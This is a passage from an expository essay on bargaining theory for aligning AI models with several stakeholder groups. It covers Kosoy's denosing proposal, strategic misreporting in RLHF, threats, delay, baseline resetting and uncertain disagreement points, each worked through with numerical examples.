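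A single bargain from that point would guarantee each person something at least as good as death, but this can be very little for somebody whom many others hate. Suppose several people want to persecute one man. Everybody gets 0 if they all die. Leaving him alone is worth 6 to each persecutor and 10 to him, while persecuting him is worth 10 to each of them and 1 to him. With one persecutor, the Nash solution leaves him alone. With 23 or more, it persecutes him for certain, because their many small gains outweigh his loss in the product of everyone's utilities. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does better, as Kosoy expected, but it still gives a high chance of persecution, 31%, however many persecutors there are.

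Her two-stage version tries to remove the problem as follows.

1. Every living person is a party. Each person i has a utility uᵢ that depends on i's own experiences xᵢ, other people's experiences, and y, which stands for everything that nobody can observe directly.
2. A modified utility leaves out preferences about other people's experiences. It scores each outcome as if everyone else had the experiences that person i would most like them to have: Dᵢuᵢ(xᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible experiences x′ of other people. Kosoy calls this "denosing".
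3. The parties bargain with the modified utilities, and the disagreement point is that everyone dies. This gives a provisional outcome.
4. The original utilities determine how much each person really gets from the provisional outcome. These amounts are the new disagreement point.
5. The parties bargain again from the new point, this time with their original utilities, and the result is final.

In the example, the persecutors' modified utilities are 10 whether or not anyone harms the man, because each persecutor's utility is calculated as if he were suffering anyway. He is the only one with a stake in the first bargain, so under it no one harms him. The new disagreement point gives him 10, and persecution would put him below that, so the second bargain can't reintroduce it. The second bargain still allows trades. For example, if two people each have something in their private world that they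 barely care about and the other can't stand, both can agree to give it up.

The problem with denosing is that it treats concern for strangers the same way as malice. Group 2 in the running example worries about what other people will do with information about medicines. If that worry is entirely about other people's experiences, group 2's modified utility is the same for every reply. The first bargain then results in the full answer F, which sets the new disagreement point at (10, 0), and the second bargain can't move away from it. Group 2 ends up with 0, the least that any of the four replies gives it, and can do better only by offering group 1 something on another topic.

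Kosoy accepts this kind of result. She would rather tolerate faraway things she disapproves of than let other people control her life, and gives the example of a majority that wants to forbid gay sex everywhere. Her argument is strong when the people involved have chosen for themselves, but much weaker when a child finds the overdose instructions.

The two stages also weaken the guarantee that motivated the starting point. Someone who cares deeply about other people's suffering might consider the provisional outcome worse than extinction, but the first bargain leaves out that concern and the second takes the provisional outcome as given. Denosing also doesn't exclude every cruel preference. A person might want an experience that contains an exact simulation of somebody else in pain, and the first bargain would protect that preference because the simulation is part of the person's own experience.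 Kosoy hoped that a better formal theory would rule out such simulations, but she didn't claim to have one.

Denosing also leaves preferences about y, the unobserved part of the world, in place. Kosoy suggested a stronger version that removes these too, for people whose demands would otherwise block any agreement. This includes people who would sincerely choose extinction over a future with some suffering. Someone would have to decide whom to apply it to, and it could exclude the concerns of altruists who seriously fear extreme suffering.

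Finally, extinction is a suitable starting point only if it is what would happen if the parties failed to agree. The developers might instead launch their AI anyway or wait and try again, and most people would prefer either to extinction. Even if the prediction of extinction is right, some people would lose less from it than others. Someone who regards death as only slightly worse than their present life needs the agreement less, and so has the same advantage in the first bargain that refusal gives to group 2.

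## When the disagreement point is uncertain, moves or is manipulated

A group that would lose little if talks failed gets more from the bargain, so every group has a reason to claim this. With refusal as the fallback, the Nash solution is (3, 7.5) if both groups report their values honestly. If group 2 claims that refusal is worth 7 to it instead of 6, the solution moves to the referral C, at (2, 8), and group 2 gains half a point. The lie is hard to detect because group 2 still ranks the four replies in the same order. If its raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with utilities as scores, then to support the lie they only need to pick refusal over the referral 27% of the time instead of 12%, and over the qualified answer Q 88% of the time instead of 73%.

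Other fallbacks reward different lies. When the fallback is the worst point and the harmful response X is on the list, group 1 gets 4 if it honestly reports how much X harms it, and 8 if it reports that X is no worse than a refusal. The rule therefore rewards the group that X hurts most for hiding the harm.

| Fallback | False report | Honest Nash solution | After the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
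| Refusal | Group 2 values refusal at 7, not 6 | (3, 7.5) | (2, 8) |
| Worst point, X on the list | Group 1 values X at 0, not −10 | (4, 7) | (8, 5) |
| Random dictator, reported referral E on the list | Group 2 values E at 8.2, not 7.9 | (8, 5) | (4.9, 6.55) |
| Present model | Group 1 values the referral at 4, not 2 | (8.6, 3.5) | (8.85, 2.88) |

These results come from the theory, and real raters may not be this calculating. But the lies are dangerous if both sides tell them. Suppose refusal is the fallback and group 1 claims it is worth 6. If group 2 is honest, the Nash solution is (6, 6). If group 2 also lies and claims 7, no policy satisfies both claims, so the model refuses and the groups get (0, 6), which is worse for both than the bargain they would reach if both were honest.

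### What truthful feedback costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who answer strategically to steer the trained policy. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise their expected utility by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labellers do. The goal is to maximise average utility rather than to reach a bargain.

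In one of its examples, a labeller manipulates a version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximises total welfare. Response a has half a unit of each of two features, and response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Labeller 1 values only the first feature and labeller 2 only the second, so a has the larger total, 1 against 0.75. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for a falls to 0.5 and the method chooses b. Labeller 1 then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and labeller 2 gets nothing. In the worst case, a single labeller can bring average welfare close to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

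Preventing this can greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, every strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average utility, however much data it has. Their proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options, and each kind of rule does badly on some set of preferences. This part of the argument doesn't depend on what the method maximises, so a bargaining rule that relies on reports can't avoid the problem by maximising a product instead of a sum.

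Drawing one labeller by lot and doing what that person wants does achieve 1/k, provided that no utility is below zero. Nobody gains by lying, because the system either ignores them or gives them exactly what they ask for. For the two groups, this lottery gives the random-dictator point, (6, 4), so removing the incentive to lie means giving up Q, which is better for both. Using the lottery only as the disagreement point for a bargain brings that incentive back, as the third row of the table shows.

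Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature, takes the median weight across labellers, and chooses the policy with the best score under a pessimistic allowance for estimation error. The median limits exaggeration because a labeller above it can't raise it by becoming more extreme. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, and the policy approaches the best average as the numbers of labellers and comparisons both increase.

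These guarantees require that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The four replies don't meet this condition if each reply is its own feature, since giving one reply more often means giving another less often. The convergence result also requires the median weights to be close to the mean. If 60% of labellers belonged to group 1 and 40% to group 2, the median would be group 1's weights, and the model would always give the full answer F. The method is therefore more promising for a population with many scattered opinions than for one with two camps.

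An arbitrator can sometimes do better if the parties know each other well. In *Arbitration of two-party disputes under ignorance*, Kalai and Rosenthal (1978) show how an arbitrator who knows nothing about a dispute can check two fully informed parties' reports against each other. Telling the truth is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by lying if the other is honest. In a crude version, each group reports both groups' values for refusal, and everyone gets the error message if the reports differ, so a group that lies while the other is honest ends up worse off.

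The scheme could suit two organisations with long experience of each other, such as a patients' association and a medical regulator, but not anonymous raters, who don't know what refusal is worth to the other side. In the crude version, two parties can also safely report the same lie if each expects the other to, so honesty is one of many equilibria.

### Threats

A party can also try to change the fallback instead of lying about it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the model of threats that Nash published in 1953. In this model, each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. Together, these commitments determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from it. Nash proved that the threats have an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

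The running example shows why threats that hurt both sides can still pay. If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂) and the Nash solution lies between Q and C, group 1 gets

u₁ = 9 + d₁/2 − d₂.

A threat therefore helps group 1 if carrying it out would make group 2 lose more than half as much as group 1, and it helps group 2 if group 1 would lose more than twice as much as group 2. Suppose group 1 can threaten to publish full answers on another website, which would make group 1 lose 1 and group 2 lose 3. Group 2 can threaten a campaign against group 1's other services, which would make group 2 lose 1 and group 1 lose 4.

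| If talks fail | Disagreement point | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | (0, 6) | (3, 7.5) |
| It refuses and group 1 publishes | (−1, 3) | (5.5, 6.25) |
| It refuses and group 2 campaigns | (−4, 5) | (2, 8) |
| It refuses and both act | (−5, 2) | (4.5, 6.75) |

Each group does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both make threats and the outcome is (4.5, 6.75). Neither group carries out its threat in the model, but if talks did fail, both would get much less than from a plain refusal.

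The model assumes that threats are binding. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often bind themselves to their threats. Once talks have failed, group 1 would lose a point by publishing and gain nothing, so group 2 could reasonably treat the threat as a bluff. A threat is credible if the party making it would want to carry it out anyway, or if a contract or law compels it to.

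Paid raters who never meet cannot make threats of this kind, though they can still misreport. Stakeholders with power outside the training process can make such threats. A publisher can withhold data, a large customer can leave and a government can restrict a product. A developer that lets such parties negotiate over a model should expect them to try to influence the fallback as well as the agreement. Announcing in advance that the fallback is refusal only partly prevents this, because group 1's website changes what refusal is worth without changing what the model does.

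### Delay, breakdown and leaving

"No agreement" can mean that the parties are still arguing, that something has ended the talks for good, or that one party has left for a better offer. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models in which parties take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they are impatient in the first model and because talks might break down in the second. Both models lead to a Nash solution when the pressure to settle becomes very small, but with different disagreement points.

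With impatience, what matters is what the parties get during the delay. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, gives a short derivation. Measure each group's gains from what it gets while it waits, let τ be the time between offers and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the rates at which the groups discount the future. Group 1 would offer gains of (p₁, p₂), and group 2 would offer (q₁, q₂). Each offers the other just enough to make waiting for the next turn pointless:

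p₂ = e^(−ρ₂τ) × q₂ and q₁ = e^(−ρ₁τ) × p₁.

Raise the first equation to the power 1/ρ₂ and the second to the power 1/ρ₁. Both then contain the factor e^(−τ), and eliminating it gives

p₁^(1/ρ₁) × p₂^(1/ρ₂) = q₁^(1/ρ₁) × q₂^(1/ρ₂).

The two offers therefore have the same weighted Nash product. As τ shrinks, they converge on the frontier point where this product is largest. The weights reflect patience, and the disagreement point is the situation during the delay.

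If the main pressure is the risk that some outside event ends the talks, the disagreement point is instead the result of that breakdown. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues also covers the cases in between. If talks break down at rate λ, the result is worth bᵢ to group i, and the delay itself is worth 0 to both groups, the disagreement utility is

dᵢ = λbᵢ / (λ + ρᵢ).

Suppose users get the error message, worth (0, 0), while the groups negotiate, and a regulator might step in and impose refusal, worth (0, 6). If the groups are equally impatient and λ is twice their discount rate, the disagreement point is (0, 4) and the Nash solution is (5, 6.5). As the discount rate becomes negligible compared with λ, the solution approaches (3, 7.5).

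An outside option works differently from a disagreement point. A party can take it at any time, so mentioning it helps only if it is worth more than the deal on offer. Suppose group 2 can walk away and get a refusing model, worth 6 to it. Bargaining with the error message as the disagreement point would lead to Q, which gives group 2 only 5, so group 1 has to raise its offer to 6 and the result is (6, 6). If walking away were worth 4, group 2 would stay and the result would be Q. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found in *An outside option experiment* that this prediction performed well against the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement points. The "deal-me-out" rule follows the same logic.

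Several fallbacks proposed for AI fit these roles. If the deployed model keeps running while the groups argue, its present behaviour is the state during delay. Refusal could also be the state during delay, if the model declined contested questions until the groups agreed, or it could be the result of a breakdown. A separate or rival model is usually an outside option. Someone who wants to base the disagreement point on what would really happen therefore has to describe how the bargaining would proceed, even though raters who only answer comparisons do not bargain.

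Binmore goes further and denies that the Nash solution has any ethical merit. In his view, it predicts what self-interested people would settle on, while ethical decisions require comparisons between people's utilities, which Nash's axioms exclude. His conclusion seems too strong if the alternative is to compare utilities in an arbitrary common unit. But his argument does mean that the models of delay and breakdown show what powerful stakeholders would probably get if they negotiated for themselves, not whether a fallback is fair.

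### Agents that disagree about the rule

Two developers might also build agents that negotiate with each other and give them different bargaining rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested this with small learning agents. In one repeated game, two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. A rule that maximises the sum of the payoffs selects B, and a rule that favours the worse-off agent selects S. The Nash product is highest when the agents decide between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see.

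Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse if they used the same standard of fairness, or welfare function, and much worse if they used different ones. Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions and let it switch when the other agent seemed to be following a different one. With this change, the agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no welfare function in common. But flexible agents could be exploited, because an agent that accepted two welfare functions ended up following whichever one its inflexible partner used.

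Agreeing on Nash's formula wouldn't prevent such failures. An agent that treats refusal as the fallback expects (3, 7.5), and one that treats the present model as the fallback expects (8.6, 3.5), so each would regard the other's proposal as unreasonable.

The 2021 agents used lookup tables or simple neural networks and knew each other's rewards. More recent experiments use language models, but Ali's veto games showed that agreement is still far from guaranteed.

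### Resetting the baseline

A developer rarely reaches a bargain in one training run. It may train partway, release the result and start the next round from that model. If it uses each round's starting model as the disagreement point, that point moves every round.

In *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (1991), Hans Peters and Eric van Damme proposed an axiom that if the disagreement point moves part of the way straight towards the agreement, the agreement should stay the same. They characterised the Nash solution using axioms about the disagreement point, mainly this one, without contraction independence, which is Nash's most disputed axiom. Someone who rejects contraction independence may therefore still have a reason to accept Nash's rule.

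If the disagreement point is refusal, at (0, 6), the Nash solution is (3, 7.5). Moving the disagreement point halfway to that solution, to (1.5, 6.75), doesn't change the solution. The remaining gains fall from 3 and 1.5 to 1.5 and 0.75, but their ratio, which determines the exchange rate between the groups' points, stays the same.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts from (3.6, 7.2) to (3.35, 7.32) when the disagreement point moves from refusal halfway to the original solution. This move cuts group 1's greatest possible gain from 6 to 3, but group 2's only from 2 to 1.4, because group 2 can still get the referral. Group 2 therefore gets a larger share of the remaining gains. If the developer resets the disagreement point after every tiny step, the path ends at the continuous Raiffa solution, in which the disagreement point keeps moving towards the current ideal point. Peters and van Damme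 gave the first axiomatic characterisation of that solution.

| Resetting the baseline | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Never | (3, 7.5) | (3.6, 7.2) |
| After every half-step | (3, 7.5) | (3.33, 7.34) |
| Continuously | (3, 7.5) | (3.21, 7.39) |

Nash's advantage depends on the groups' utilities moving in a straight line towards the agreed outcome. Binmore illustrates this with a firm whose workers and managers gradually give up old privileges in exchange for a better arrangement. If either side can demand a new bargain at any stage, only a straight path leads to the outcome they first agreed on. There is no particular reason to expect training to follow such a path.

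Suppose a cautious developer begins with the easiest improvement and replaces half of the refusals with referrals. This gives (1, 7), which both groups prefer to refusal. But a Nash bargain from there leads to (2.5, 7.75) instead of (3, 7.5). If the developer replaces all the refusals with referrals, the model reaches C, at (2, 8), and group 2 can block any further change. Although every step helped both groups, taking the steps in this order leaves group 1 with 2 instead of 3, a third less.

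Resetting can also make accidents permanent. Suppose training starts from the present model D, at (8, 2), and is meant to reach (8.6, 3.5) but lands on (6, 5). The next bargain starts from there and gives (7, 5.5). Group 1 ends up a point worse off than at the start, although each bargain satisfied the no-loss rule.

The developer could avoid both problems by recording each group's original disagreement utilities and using them in every round. Binmore also describes a parallel case, in which two criminals exchange heroin for money a little at a time. If what they get while haggling stays the same throughout, any series of exchanges that keeps making both better off will work. In training, the original baseline has to keep the same meaning, which becomes harder as users, prompts and utilities change. A developer would also have to decide when a baseline is too old to matter.

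### Agreeing before the fallback is clear

Sometimes nobody knows yet what will happen without an agreement. For example, a regulator might be about to decide whether the model may keep answering questions about medicines. Chun and Thomson studied this problem in two 1990 papers, *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* and *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*. The parties can wait for the decision and then bargain, or settle now using the average of the possible disagreement points.

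Suppose the disagreement point is equally likely to be refusal or the present model. If the groups wait to find out which, the Nash solution gives them (3, 7.5) or (8.6, 3.5), an average of (5.8, 5.5). If they settle now, using the average disagreement point of (4, 4), it gives them (7, 5.5), which is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, settling now is better for both groups, giving them (6.54, 5.73) compared with an average of (6.1, 5.35) from waiting.

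Nash's rule doesn't guarantee that settling early helps everyone. Suppose the two possible fallbacks are refusal and the error message. Waiting is worth (5.5, 6.25) on average, while settling now gives (6, 6), so group 2 would rather wait. On a single straight stretch of the frontier, waiting would make no difference because the Nash solution moves in proportion to the disagreement point. That proportionality fails here because the bargain from the error message is stuck at the corner Q.

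The egalitarian solution always passes this test. Suppose it gives every party a gain of g from one possible disagreement point and h from the other. If the two points are equally likely, an even mix of the two agreements gives every party a gain of (g + h)/2 over the average disagreement point. The feasible set is convex, so it contains this mix, and the best equal gain from the average point is at least (g + h)/2. But applying the solution still requires a common unit for the parties' utilities. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) places the egalitarian and Nash solutions in one family of "linear" solutions and shows which additional axioms separate its members.

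Even when both groups want to settle early, one may want to withdraw once the regulator has decided. Suppose they agree on (7, 5.5). If the regulator then imposes refusal, group 2 would prefer that outcome, which gives it 6 instead of 5.5. If the regulator lets the present model stand, group 1 would prefer that, which gives it 8 instead of 7. One group will wish it had waited in either case, so the early agreement works only if neither group can withdraw.
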